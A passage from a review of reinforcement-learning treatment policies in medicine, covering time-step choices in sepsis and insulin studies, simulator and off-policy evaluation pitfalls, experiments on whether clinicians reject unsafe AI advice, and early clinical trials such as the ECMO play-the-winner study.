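Frost and colleagues then prepared these data in four ways. One version kept the original decision times. Another treated every ten-minute step as a new decision, even when the insulin rate had not changed. The other two averaged the data into two-hour and four-hour windows, with the shifted pairing. On each version they trained three algorithms: conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning and plain imitation of the recorded actions. They repeated each combination 50 times and tested the learned policies on virtual patients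 not used in training.

Both Q-learning methods did best with the original decision times and clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. With four-hour windows, every algorithm did worse than the clinician whose data it had learned from, and up to 60% worse than the same algorithm trained on the original times. Results with two-hour windows fell between those of the ten-minute and four-hour versions and did not improve on the clinician's. When the imitation algorithm learned from averaged data, nearly all of its episodes ended early because glucose reached an extreme level.

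Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) overestimated policies trained on averaged data. It predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as the clinician's, but these policies only matched the clinician or did worse. The evaluation data had the same distortions as the training data, so a dose that wrongly looked good in training also looked good in evaluation. With the original decision times, FQE's predictions for the two Q-learning methods were reasonably accurate.

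That accuracy is encouraging, but the simulated clinician chose doses from the same measurements the learners received, while real doctors also respond to things the database leaves out. The experiment shows that FQE can work when the records preserve the timing and contain the reasons for treatment, and that losing the timing alone makes it fail.

The ten-minute version failed for a different reason. If a clinician leaves an insulin rate unchanged for two hours, this version records 12 separate decisions, so the learner is trained as if it could correct the rate every ten minutes. In use, a rate that would be safe for ten minutes may have to stay in place for two hours. Yet these policies also did worse than expected when they could act every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that making more decisions gave the policies more opportunities to drift into unfamiliar situations.

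Frost and colleagues found much the same pattern in a simple computer game in which a player must cross a grid without stepping into lava. The damage therefore does not depend on the details of the diabetes equations. Its size in a real hospital is less certain, because the simulated clinician returned at random times, while real staff come back sooner when a patient is getting worse. The simulator also provided only the glucose level, insulin rate, time of day and recent carbohydrates. They acknowledge that averaging may do more harm with so few measurements than it would with a full hospital record.

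### Whether to shift the measurements

Tang and colleagues recommend the shift because it removes information from the future. Frost and colleagues agree that it does, but think the shift is why cause and effect are reversed in the insulin records. They would stop using fixed windows altogether.

The trial does not show that shifting is worse than using the same window, because both sets of averaged data used the shift and there was no unshifted version to compare. The poor results could also come from averaging away dangerous glucose levels, merging decisions, or training on four-hour steps for a task with roughly hourly decisions. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to train policies with each pairing and test both in the simulator.

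If a study has to use windows, the shift lets a hospital calculate the policy's input before the policy is applied. But it also removes from the state the measurement that prompted the treatment. This introduces confounding by indication, even though the database contained the reason for the treatment. The problem matters most for drugs that staff adjust within minutes, such as insulin and noradrenaline, and should matter less for a decision that doctors make once a day based on that morning's results. Frost and colleagues measured the reversal only for insulin, so its frequency in sepsis records is unknown.

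The alternative is to record the patient's condition at each actual decision and tell the learner how long it was until the next one. A *semi-Markov* method does this by changing the learning target to

r + γ^Δt V(s′)

where Δt is the number of time steps between decisions and r includes the discounted rewards collected in between. With γ at 0.99 for each ten-minute step, the value of the next state counts for 0.99 after ten minutes and 0.89 after two hours. An ordinary method would use 0.99 for both. Fatemi, Wu and Petch (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, adapted three offline algorithms in this way. In simulations with variable timing, the adapted versions learned the optimal policy and the ordinary versions did not. They reported similar results on records of patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents clots, though records cannot confirm which policy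 is optimal.

A policy can also choose when to make its next decision. In MedGym, this lowered the average organ-failure score from 7.96 to 7.45 for policies trained on the whole cohort, and from 6.41 to 6.20 for policies trained on the patient's own model. But with the patient-specific policies, the score at the end of treatment rose from 5.63 to 5.87, and patients spent slightly less time with a safe lactate level. Wang and colleagues trained each policy only once, so differences this small could be due to chance. MedGym also still involves some resampling, because its developers placed the hospital measurements on a regular grid and filled the gaps with earlier values before fitting the patient models.

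### Shorter steps in sepsis

A simpler response is to keep the windows fixed but shorten them. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. They used the shifted pairing and trained policies with batch-constrained Q-learning, which rules out treatments that clinicians rarely gave.

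The policies were hard to compare because one that acts every hour does not make the same decisions as one that acts every eight hours. Sun and Tang therefore converted each policy's doses to evaluate all four on data with the same window length. The table gives results on one-hour data for the more stable of their two training methods. The reward was 100 for survival and zero for death, so the values can be read as survival percentages. The clinicians' figure was 94.1.

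| Window used in training | Estimated value (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5 to 97.9) | 48 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (94.1 to 98.0) | 47 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (94.0 to 99.4) | 26 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (91.6 to 96.4) | 50 |

Sun and Tang conclude that policies trained on one-hour and two-hour windows were the best and most stable overall. The evidence that they improve survival is weak, because the four policies' intervals overlap and the four-hour policy has the highest value but the smallest effective sample. On four-hour data, the policies trained on one-hour, two-hour and four-hour windows all scored about 94.9. The ranking changed with the other training method.

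The conversion also limits what these comparisons can show. When Sun and Tang tested an hourly policy on four-hour data, they had to assume that it would repeat its first dose for all four hours, because the data did not show the patient's condition in between. The test therefore removed the main advantage of an hourly policy, its ability to respond sooner.

Shorter windows also make off-policy evaluation less precise because they divide each stay into more decisions. An 80-hour record contains ten decisions with eight-hour windows and 80 with one-hour windows. Among Sun and Tang's candidate policies, the effective sample size reached over 350 on eight-hour data but only about 80 on one-hour data. A researcher who shortens the windows to represent treatment more faithfully may then have too few comparable patients to judge the policy.

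Unlike Frost and colleagues, Sun and Tang could not check their estimates against true results. One-hour windows would not remove most of the reversals that Frost and colleagues found, because staff usually responded to abnormal glucose within 15 minutes.

### Testing a policy in the model that trained it

Running a simulator more times gives a more precise estimate of how well a policy works on simulated patients, but it does not correct errors in how the simulator represents real ones. The risk of a misleading result is greatest when the policy was trained on the same simulator, because training favours treatments whose benefits the simulator overestimates.

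Suppose 25 doses each save 80% of real patients, but the model's estimates are off by random amounts, typically 5 percentage points. The highest of the 25 estimates will be about 90%. A learner will choose the dose with that estimate, and testing it on a million virtual patients in the same model will still show about 90% surviving. Some of the gap between random and optimal treatment in ICU-Sepsis may come from the same kind of error, because the optimal policy was chosen using estimates that sometimes rest on little more than 20 cases.

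A second simulator, built from different patients, would expose random errors like these, but not a bias that both sets of records share. In the earlier example of confounding by indication, the low dose appeared to save 86% of patients and the high dose 63%. A simulator built by counting outcomes under each dose would give every virtual patient those same chances of survival. Giving everyone the low dose would actually save 70%, and giving everyone the high dose would save 76%. Testing policies in this simulator would therefore favor the low dose, the worse policy, and overstate its survival rate by 16 percentage points.

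*Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning* (2022) used a simulator generated from the transition probabilities in the records. Success in such a simulator shows that the algorithm can solve the model, but it does not support a claim that the algorithm treats patients better than doctors do, because any bias in how doctors chose treatments is built into the test.

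MedGym has a similar problem in its most favourable comparison. Policies trained on each patient's own model achieved lower organ-failure scores than policies trained on the whole cohort, but they were tested on the same model they were trained on. Wang and colleagues therefore treat these results as an upper limit on what personalisation could achieve. A fairer comparison uses policies trained on groups of similar patients, excluding the test patient. With fixed timing, these policies produced a lower final score than the cohort policy in 71% of test patients. But Wang and colleagues chose each patient's group using a model fitted to that patient's record, which a hospital would not have when treatment begins.

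Research on health apps, where no equations describe how users behave, offers a partial remedy. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) recommends building several simulators with different but plausible assumptions and testing every candidate algorithm in all of them. An algorithm that succeeds in only one simulator probably depends on that simulator's assumptions, but even one that succeeds in all of them may depend on an assumption they share. For example, if ten sepsis simulators all treat an untried dose as an average one, the dose will appear safe in all ten even if it is harmful.

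The diabetes simulator has better evidence behind it because its developers did not have to infer the effects of insulin from doctors' choices. They calibrated the 2017 version with an experiment that used tracers to follow glucose through the body after a meal. No comparable experiment supports the sepsis simulators. Wang and colleagues point out that checking MedGym against another hospital's records would not solve this problem, because those records would also lack the outcomes of treatments that patients did not receive. Stronger evidence would have to come from deliberately changing treatment, independent measurements of physiology, or records with more varied treatment and defensible assumptions about why doctors chose it.

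## Experiments with clinicians who receive the advice

Most developers of treatment policies expect a clinician to see each recommendation and decide whether to follow it. This check protects patients only if clinicians recognise bad advice. Tests on records or simulated patients cannot show whether they do, so researchers have given doctors advice about past or invented cases and recorded what they prescribed.

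### Ways to present the advice

The simplest design shows the clinician one treatment, such as a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor for the next four hours. The clinician can't tell from this whether another dose is almost as good. A *set-valued policy* gives every treatment whose estimated value is close to the best, so the clinician can choose according to side effects, cost or the patient's wishes.

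Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, worked out how to build the set. Let V*(s) be the value of state s under the best possible treatment, and let ζ be the share of that value the user is willing to give up. The set π(s) contains every action for which

Q^π(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) V*(s)

Q^π is a worst-case value. It assumes that at each later decision the clinician picks the worst treatment on offer:

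Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ min over a′ in π(s′) of Q^π(s′, a′) ]

A more obvious rule would assume that all later choices are the best possible, which could let small losses build up. If each of 18 decisions loses 5%, the patient is left with 40% of the best achievable value.

Suppose the best first dose gives an 84% chance of survival and ζ is 0.05, so the threshold is 79.8%. Another dose gives an 80% chance if the best treatment follows, but 78% if the clinician later picks the worst option on the list. The obvious rule would include this dose, but Tang and colleagues' rule leaves it out because 78% is below the threshold.

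They prove that exactly one such set of acceptable treatments exists if patients can never return to an earlier state and no reward is negative. Their sepsis data from MIMIC-III meet neither condition. With ζ at 0.05, a 5% margin, half of the states had more than one acceptable treatment, and healthier patients generally had more options. Offering the set instead of the single best action lowered the policy's value by 8% according to one doubly robust estimate, which is more than the margin allows, and by 3% according to another estimate.

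In some states, very high doses of both drugs counted as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that patients in these states were so ill that neither choice made much difference. But confounding by indication could also hide a real difference between the two choices. A clinician who saw both on the list could wrongly conclude that either was safe.

A system can also *defer*, giving no recommendation when its uncertainty exceeds a limit. For example, a hospital might let the program recommend a dose only if at least 50 comparable patients have received it. Deferral guards against errors in unfamiliar cases but, like pessimism, not against confounding. Like the theorems on mentors, it also assumes that the clinician can decide well when the program gives no recommendation.

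In *silent mode*, the system runs on live patients, but their clinicians do not see its output. Researchers can check that the data arrive in time and count how often the advice differs from the treatment given. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal, 2020) proposes a similar comparison on past records, called "shadow mode". Clinicians see the same patient history as the system and enter a dose and how uncertain they are about it. The researchers then check whether the system's dose falls within each clinician's uncertainty range.

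In a pilot, three consultants assessed ten patients. For vasopressors, 23% of the doses from a model of the AI Clinician's type fell outside the range of all three, compared with 3% of the doses patients had received and 3% of those from Li and colleagues' own model. The figures are consistent with only 30 decisions in total, which would make the 23% seven doses. Researchers can use such comparisons to find advice that no doctor would accept before anyone acts on it, but not to learn how doctors respond once they see the advice, or whether the doctors or the program are right when they disagree.

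### Hazards in the AI Clinician's advice

The more often the advice is dangerous, the more a clinician has to catch. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) studied this for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazards, each an overdose or underdose of fluid or vasopressor. They then counted how often clinicians had given such doses across 984,269 decision points from MIMIC-III.

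| Hazardous treatment | Patients at risk | Decision points at risk | Clinicians did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg | 29,089 | 54% |
| Vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Mean arterial pressure at most 55 and central venous pressure at most 5 | 661 | 54% |
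| More than 240 ml of fluid an hour | Mean arterial pressure at least 75, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated, central venous pressure at least 15 | 9,409 | 37% |

The AI Clinician recommended three of the hazardous treatments less often than clinicians gave them. For the third treatment in the table, the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the program was only slightly safer by this measure. Clinicians made a hazardous decision at 21,489 decision points, or 2.2% of the total, and the program recommended one at 20,079, or about one in every 49.

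Festor and colleagues then retrained the program with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, which reduced the number of these decisions to 18,929. The penalty discourages them but doesn't forbid them. Since each hazard is defined by a fixed threshold on recorded measurements, software could block all of them when the program gives advice. Such a filter would still miss hazards not on its list. Festor and colleagues mention several, including giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure.

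The clinicians' figures are not error rates, because some of their decisions may have been reasonable. Clinicians left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate, perhaps because these patients were otherwise doing well. Some dying patients also remained in the data, although the researchers had tried to exclude them. For the same reasons, some of the program's recommendations that were counted as hazardous might also have been reasonable. The study did not measure patient outcomes.

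The estimated values are hard to believe. The original policy scored 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the clinicians 0. If the scale is the same as in the first version of the AI Clinician, 99.5 would mean that almost no patients with sepsis die.

### How advice changes prescriptions

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to each prescribe fluid and vasopressor on a computer for 16 patients. For each patient, the doctors saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation with a list of the measurements that had influenced it most.

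The program's advice changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour and the vasopressor dose by an average of 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute. When the advice came with an explanation, the average changes were 85 ml and 0.05 micrograms. After doctors saw other doctors' doses, the changes were 70 ml and 0.04 micrograms, and neither was statistically significant. These averages count a change in either direction as positive, so ordinary variation between doctors accounts for part of them.

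Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the advice. A hospital would therefore learn little about whether the explanations affect treatment by asking its staff if they find them helpful. The experiment also could not show whether the new doses were better, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer records and asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four past patients. Each clinician saw the program's advice for three of the four. The researchers picked moments when its advice differed from what most clinicians had done.

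Clinicians chose the program's combination of fluid and vasopressor changes 42% of the time when they saw its advice and 33% of the time when they did not, so the advice had little effect on how often they fully agreed with the program. Explanations made the program seem more useful but did not change how often clinicians agreed with it.

In the recordings, seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout, two accepted some part of it every time, and three either followed it completely or rejected it. The other twelve negotiated, taking the parts they liked. For example, one agreed with a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to try fluid first and wait a couple of hours. Participants were more willing to accept surprising advice when the patient seemed stable.

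Some of the resistance came from the program's design. One of its fluid levels was 75 ml over four hours, which a participant compared to sprinkling water on the patient. Eleven clinicians also wanted to examine the patient, for example with ultrasound or by raising the legs to see whether blood pressure responded. The program had no such information, so a doctor who overrides it may be acting on better evidence.

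### Whether doctors stop unsafe advice

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested this in a mock intensive-care room with a mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 doctors saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they prescribed doses, saw a recommendation, prescribed again, and said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves, four safe and two unsafe for each doctor.

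Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's summary gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping it. The 29% excludes such requests, so 83% is the fairer figure to compare it with.

The 17% of unsafe recommendations that doctors did not reject amounts to about 13 of 76. The doctors faced no time pressure and made only one decision per patient. The unsafe doses were also extreme. According to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), a companion paper, doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that a milder definition of "unsafe" might have led to fewer rejections.

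Doctors with less than five years of intensive-care experience asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for more senior doctors. For junior staff, the safeguard may therefore depend on whether a senior colleague is available. When the "nurse" argued in favour of an unsafe recommendation, two of the 38 doctors, both junior, changed their minds and accepted it.

Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors. These doctors looked at the screen more after unsafe advice, but they did not look more at the explanations or go back to the monitor or chart to find out why the advice was odd. This gives little support to the idea that explanations will help doctors catch errors.

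### When the right to refuse improves treatment

A clinician who rejects advice will reject some that would have helped. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are better than what the clinician would have done and 100 are worse. Compared with the clinician's own treatment, following a good recommendation gives the patient one more day alive and out of hospital, and following a bad one gives five fewer. If the clinician rejects a recommendation, the patient gets the clinician's own treatment and neither gains nor loses days.

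| Recommendations rejected | Days gained from good advice | Days lost to bad advice | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 500 | +400 |
| 83% of bad, 29% of good | 639 | 85 | +554 |
| 40% of bad, 30% of good | 630 | 300 | +330 |

With the rates from the simulation suite, the right to refuse adds 154 days. With the second pair, clinicians still reject bad advice more often than good, but patients do worse than if the program had acted alone. Refusals improve on the program only if

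r_b × B > r_g × G

where r_b and r_g are the rejection rates for bad and good advice, B is the total harm the bad advice would do (500 days), and G is the total benefit of the good advice (900 days). Here clinicians must reject bad advice at least 1.8 times as often as good advice. If they reject both equally often, they just pull the result towards what they would have achieved alone. Equal rates can never make the pair better than both the clinician alone and the program alone.

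Refusals help less as the program improves, but they can still be worthwhile if its remaining errors are permanent. If only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations are bad, the program alone gains 880 days, and rejecting 83% of bad advice and 29% of good advice reduces the gain to 679. But if each bad recommendation loses 50 days because it kills the patient, the program alone loses 20 days, while with the same refusals it gains 526.

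Using the simulation-suite rates in this way assumes that the "safe" advice was better than the doctor's own plan. The experiment did not show that. If the two were equally good, rejecting the "safe" advice did no harm.

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, found that the gains and losses from the recommendations almost exactly cancelled out. They asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. They scored each choice from 0 to 1 against the judgement of five experts. One in three recommendations was deliberately wrong.

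Clinicians scored 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with correct advice and 0.299 with wrong advice. Their average with advice was 0.356, no better than without it, although the simulated system alone would have scored 0.667. Only the drop after wrong advice was statistically significant. The score was even lower, at 0.262, when wrong advice came with a list of the patient features behind it.

If clinicians had reacted the same way to a system that was wrong only one time in ten, their average would have risen to about 0.376. That is still far below the system's score, because clinicians made little use of correct advice. Those who knew most about machine learning followed the recommendation 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who knew nothing about it.

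### Too much trust and too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. The International AI Safety Report (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Refusing a dose in a hospital may also take extra effort if the doctor has to enter a reason or call a colleague.

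*Augmentation or erosion* (2026) reviews a breast X-ray study by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The initial run of correct suggestions probably encouraged trust, as a reliable system would in practice.

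Language models can support their advice with fluent arguments. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult answers from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in using such models and judging their output. Half received error-free answers, and the other half received answers with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

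The physicians who received flawed answers scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, it matters little that GPT-4o is now an old model. A more serious limitation is that no group worked without advice, so the trial shows that flawed advice is worse than good advice but does not show whether it is worse than none.

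Some experiments do not find this weakness. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians' accuracy held steady when a language model defended a wrong diagnosis persuasively, while laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a trial in real clinics, found no signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. However, the chatbot was not set up to give wrong advice, so the trial did not test whether the doctors would have caught errors.

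Doctors can also give good advice too little weight. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) asked 372 Danish family doctors about invented patients with possible urinary infections. Some doctors received a result described as an AI prediction, and others received one described as a dipstick test, the usual quick urine test. The two were equally accurate, but doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third largely ignored it.

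*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% on diagnostic cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians did without it. In August 2026, the trade magazine Medical Economics reported on broader research that found that adding a person to check an AI system's work lowered performance when the system was better than people.

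Differences between the tasks explain some of the apparent conflict between these results. Doctors caught most of the extreme doses in the simulation suite, where they examined a patient and wrote a prescription before seeing the advice. Radiologists missed most errors in a task where the suggestion was one category among several similar ones. How often doctors reject wrong advice depends on how obvious the error is and on what else they know, so a hospital cannot assume the rate found in a study of a different task. Most treatment policies would make subtler errors than a tenfold overdose, and clinicians missed more of the subtle errors in these experiments.

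The rate may also change with time. Medical Economics lists loss of skill as a concern alongside distrust. A doctor who has approved a program's vasopressor doses for five years, instead of choosing them every day, may no longer have a basis for refusing a strange one. The experiments described here each lasted at most a few hours, so they could not detect a gradual loss of skill.

### Evaluating the clinician and the system together

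When a clinician can refuse, patients receive neither the program's policy nor the clinician's usual one. In the simplest case, the combined policy is

π_joint(a | s) = f(s) π_AI(a | s) + (1 − f(s)) π_clinician(a | s)

where f(s) is the probability that the clinician follows the advice in state s. If the program would save 90% of some group of patients and the clinician 80%, and the clinician follows the advice half the time regardless of the patient, the pair saves 85%. Past records contain no information about f, because nobody saw the advice when the doctors treated those patients.

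Even this formula is too simple if clinicians negotiate, accepting some parts of the advice and changing others. When participants in Sivaraman and colleagues' study saw advice, they departed from the majority view of senior doctors in 36 decisions. They followed the program's recommendation in only six of these, and in the other 30 they chose a treatment that matched neither the program nor the majority. A program may recommend a vasopressor together with a little fluid because the two work well in combination, but the estimated value of that combination doesn't apply if a doctor gives the fluid now and postpones the drug. Researchers therefore need to test the policy that results when clinicians use the program, including these mixtures.

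Advice also affects what people learn from the results. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated 60 invented patients whom an AI system had labelled as highly or weakly sensitive to a new drug. The labels had no relation to the drug's effect. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw each result immediately, but they generally kept trusting the labels. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians didn't notice.

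Selective treatment can produce this mistake. Suppose a physician gives the drug to 24 of the 30 patients labeled "highly sensitive" and to 12 of the 30 labeled "weakly sensitive". On average, 18 of the first group and 12 of the second recover. The labels seem right, but the whole difference comes from who received the drug. Among treated patients alone, the recovery rate would be the same in both groups.

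A program that learns from records made while it was in use faces a similar problem. Suppose doctors follow its advice more often for stable patients. As in a concordance analysis, mortality will then be lower where they followed the advice, even if the advice has no effect. Unless the next version of the program fully accounts for how ill the patients were, it will wrongly attribute the lower mortality to the earlier advice.

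Another problem with using overrides as corrections is that a program that copies them can learn clinicians' mistakes. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, clinicians who reject 83% of bad advice and 29% of good advice make 344 overrides, and 261 of these, about three-quarters, reject good advice.

To tell whether the advice changed a clinician's decision, a hospital needs to record what the program recommended, whether the clinician saw it, and what the clinician did. It also helps to record what the clinician intended to do before seeing the advice, as Festor and colleagues did by asking for a prescription first. Without that record, a doctor who changed a dose to follow the advice looks the same in the data as one who had already chosen that dose.

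## Trials in patients

Researchers have tested very few learned treatment policies on people. Of the 50 studies from 2016 to 2026 that Frost and colleagues reviewed, three included a prospective trial in patients, two tested the policy in a simulator, and 45 relied on records alone. The trials concerned insulin for type 2 diabetes, electrical brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and exercises for men who leak urine after prostate surgery. The records-only studies include those of VentAI, which is for ventilator settings, and the OVISS vasopressin rule.

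### How trials limit permanent harm

A trial of a new treatment can kill people, and no safeguard eliminates that risk. Medical researchers accept the risk under conditions that limit how many people face it and for how long.

The first condition is *equipoise*, uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. A hospital could not justify using a learned policy that experts believed was plainly worse than usual care, or withholding from half of the patients one that they believed was plainly better. Weak evidence from hospital records can therefore be a reason to run a trial, if the policy's advice is not obviously dangerous. Patients, or relatives acting for them, must normally also consent after hearing what is uncertain.

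Early drug trials start with a few people and a low dose. In the common "3+3" design, researchers give three patients the same dose and raise it for the next group if none has a serious reaction. If one does, they treat three more at that dose and raise it only if none of those three has a serious reaction. They stop raising the dose if two or more patients react seriously. A dose that seriously harms half of patients passes this test 17% of the time, while one that harms a tenth passes 91%. The design limits the number of people harmed, but it can't detect rare harms.

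Developers can extend a learned policy's authority in steps, much as researchers gradually raise the dose in early drug trials. They can first run it in silent mode, where doctors don't see its advice, then show the advice to a few doctors, and later let the policy choose within a narrow range of doses.

Larger trials have stopping rules and an independent committee that sees each group's results while the trial is running. The rules have to allow for repeated checks. If two treatments are equally good and the committee tests for a difference five times at the usual 5% level, it has about a 14% chance of finding a "significant" difference at least once. Committees therefore demand much stronger evidence of benefit at early checks, though they may stop a trial sooner for signs of harm.

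Trials usually fix the treatment in advance. If a program keeps learning during the trial, the last patient is treated under a different policy from the first, and the average result may not describe either policy. Researchers can freeze the program during the trial, or they can test the whole learning procedure as the treatment.

### Adaptive trials in newborns

In the 1980s, doctors ran a trial in which deaths among earlier patients changed how they allocated treatment to later ones. The trial tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), which pumps a baby's blood through a machine that adds oxygen, giving failing lungs time to recover. At the time, surgeons usually had to tie off an artery in the baby's neck permanently, and the blood thinners ECMO required could cause bleeding in the brain. The alternative was conventional treatment with a ventilator and drugs, on which doctors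 expected most of the sickest babies to die.

Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the first randomised trial in 1985. They used a "play-the-winner" rule to give as few babies as possible the worse treatment. The rule works like drawing each baby's treatment from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. When a baby survives, the researchers add a ball for the treatment it received. When a baby dies, they add one for the other treatment.

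| Baby | Chance of ECMO | Treatment drawn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | ECMO | Survived |
| 2 | 2/3 | Conventional | Died |
| 3 | 3/4 | ECMO | Survived |
| 4 | 4/5 | ECMO | Survived |

The remaining babies also received ECMO. In all, 11 babies had ECMO and survived, and one had conventional treatment and died.

The rule is a simple form of online reinforcement learning, and it worked as intended, since only one baby received the treatment that did worse. But one baby's outcome is almost no evidence about how well conventional treatment works. Even if that treatment saved 80% of babies, a single baby given it would have a one in five chance of dying. Statisticians analysing the same 12 babies reached very different significance levels, depending on how they accounted for the allocation rule.

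Doctors at two Boston hospitals then ran a second trial, which O'Rourke and colleagues reported in 1989. They randomised babies in roughly equal numbers until four had died in one group, and gave every new baby after that the other treatment. Four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died, and none of the nine on ECMO did. The next 20 babies all received ECMO, and 19 survived. If the treatments had been equally good, there would have been a 5.4% chance of all four deaths in the randomised part falling in the conventional group.

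Some critics of this trial thought the evidence for ECMO was already strong enough that no baby should have gone without it, while others thought the new result was still too weak to settle the question. The consent procedure was also controversial, because the doctors asked permission only from the parents of babies assigned to ECMO. They reasoned that the other babies were getting standard care, but those babies' parents did not know that chance had decided their child's treatment.

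The trial also showed how misleading a comparison with past records could have been. Of 13 similar babies the hospitals had treated conventionally a few years earlier, only 2 (15%) had survived. In the trial, 60% of babies survived on conventional treatment and 97% on ECMO. Compared with the old records, ECMO would have appeared to raise survival by about 80 percentage points, more than twice the 37-point difference in the trial.

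A conventional British trial published in 1996 settled the main question by showing that ECMO saved lives, as Bartlett had believed. Of the 93 babies assigned to ECMO, 30 died, compared with 54 of the 92 assigned to conventional treatment. The trial stopped recruiting early on the advice of its monitoring committee. Bartlett's own trial had moved towards ECMO so quickly that it protected its patients but left other doctors unconvinced. Any learner that moves quickly towards the treatment that seems better faces the same trade-off. When the outcome is death, making the comparison more reliable may mean that more patients die on the worse treatment.

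### Insulin in hospital

Insulin dosing is an easier subject for a first trial because glucose responds within hours and a finger-prick test can measure it. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai to develop a dosing system. One part learned to predict how a patient's glucose would change. The other learned to choose doses by trial and error on those predictions and by imitating doctors.

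Each glucose reading received a reward between −1 and 1. Any reading below 3.9 millimoles per litre scored −1, so a mildly low reading of 3.8 received the same reward as a life-threatening 1.5.

The researchers tested the system in stages. An expert panel first reviewed doses for past patients. The system's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. Specialists then assessed the system's advice at the bedside for 20 patients.

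In the trial itself, 16 patients received treatment for up to five days. Doctors confirmed the doses twice a day and could reject them. They accepted 90.2% of the recommendations. Average glucose fell from 11.1 millimoles per litre in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24. The share of time patients spent in the target range of 3.9 to 10.0 rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while time below it barely changed (1.2% and 1.3%). No patient had severe hypoglycaemia (low glucose that required clinical intervention) or high glucose with ketosis (a dangerous build-up of acids).

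The trial had no control group, so the improvement could have had other causes. The patients had entered hospital to get their glucose under control, and staff gave them standard meals. When planning the size of the trial, Wang and colleagues appear to have assumed that doctors adjusting insulin in the ordinary way would lower average glucose from 11 by about 2.5, which is also the fall they observed. None of the 16 patients had severe hypoglycaemia, which is reassuring but weak evidence of safety, because that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%.

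Several of the same researchers ran a randomised trial that provides the missing comparison, though for a different system. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) assigned 149 patients in three Shanghai hospitals to five days of insulin dosing by either software or senior endocrinologists. They describe the software as AI trained on health records but do not call it reinforcement learning. Their trial began recruiting almost nine months before the 16-patient trial.

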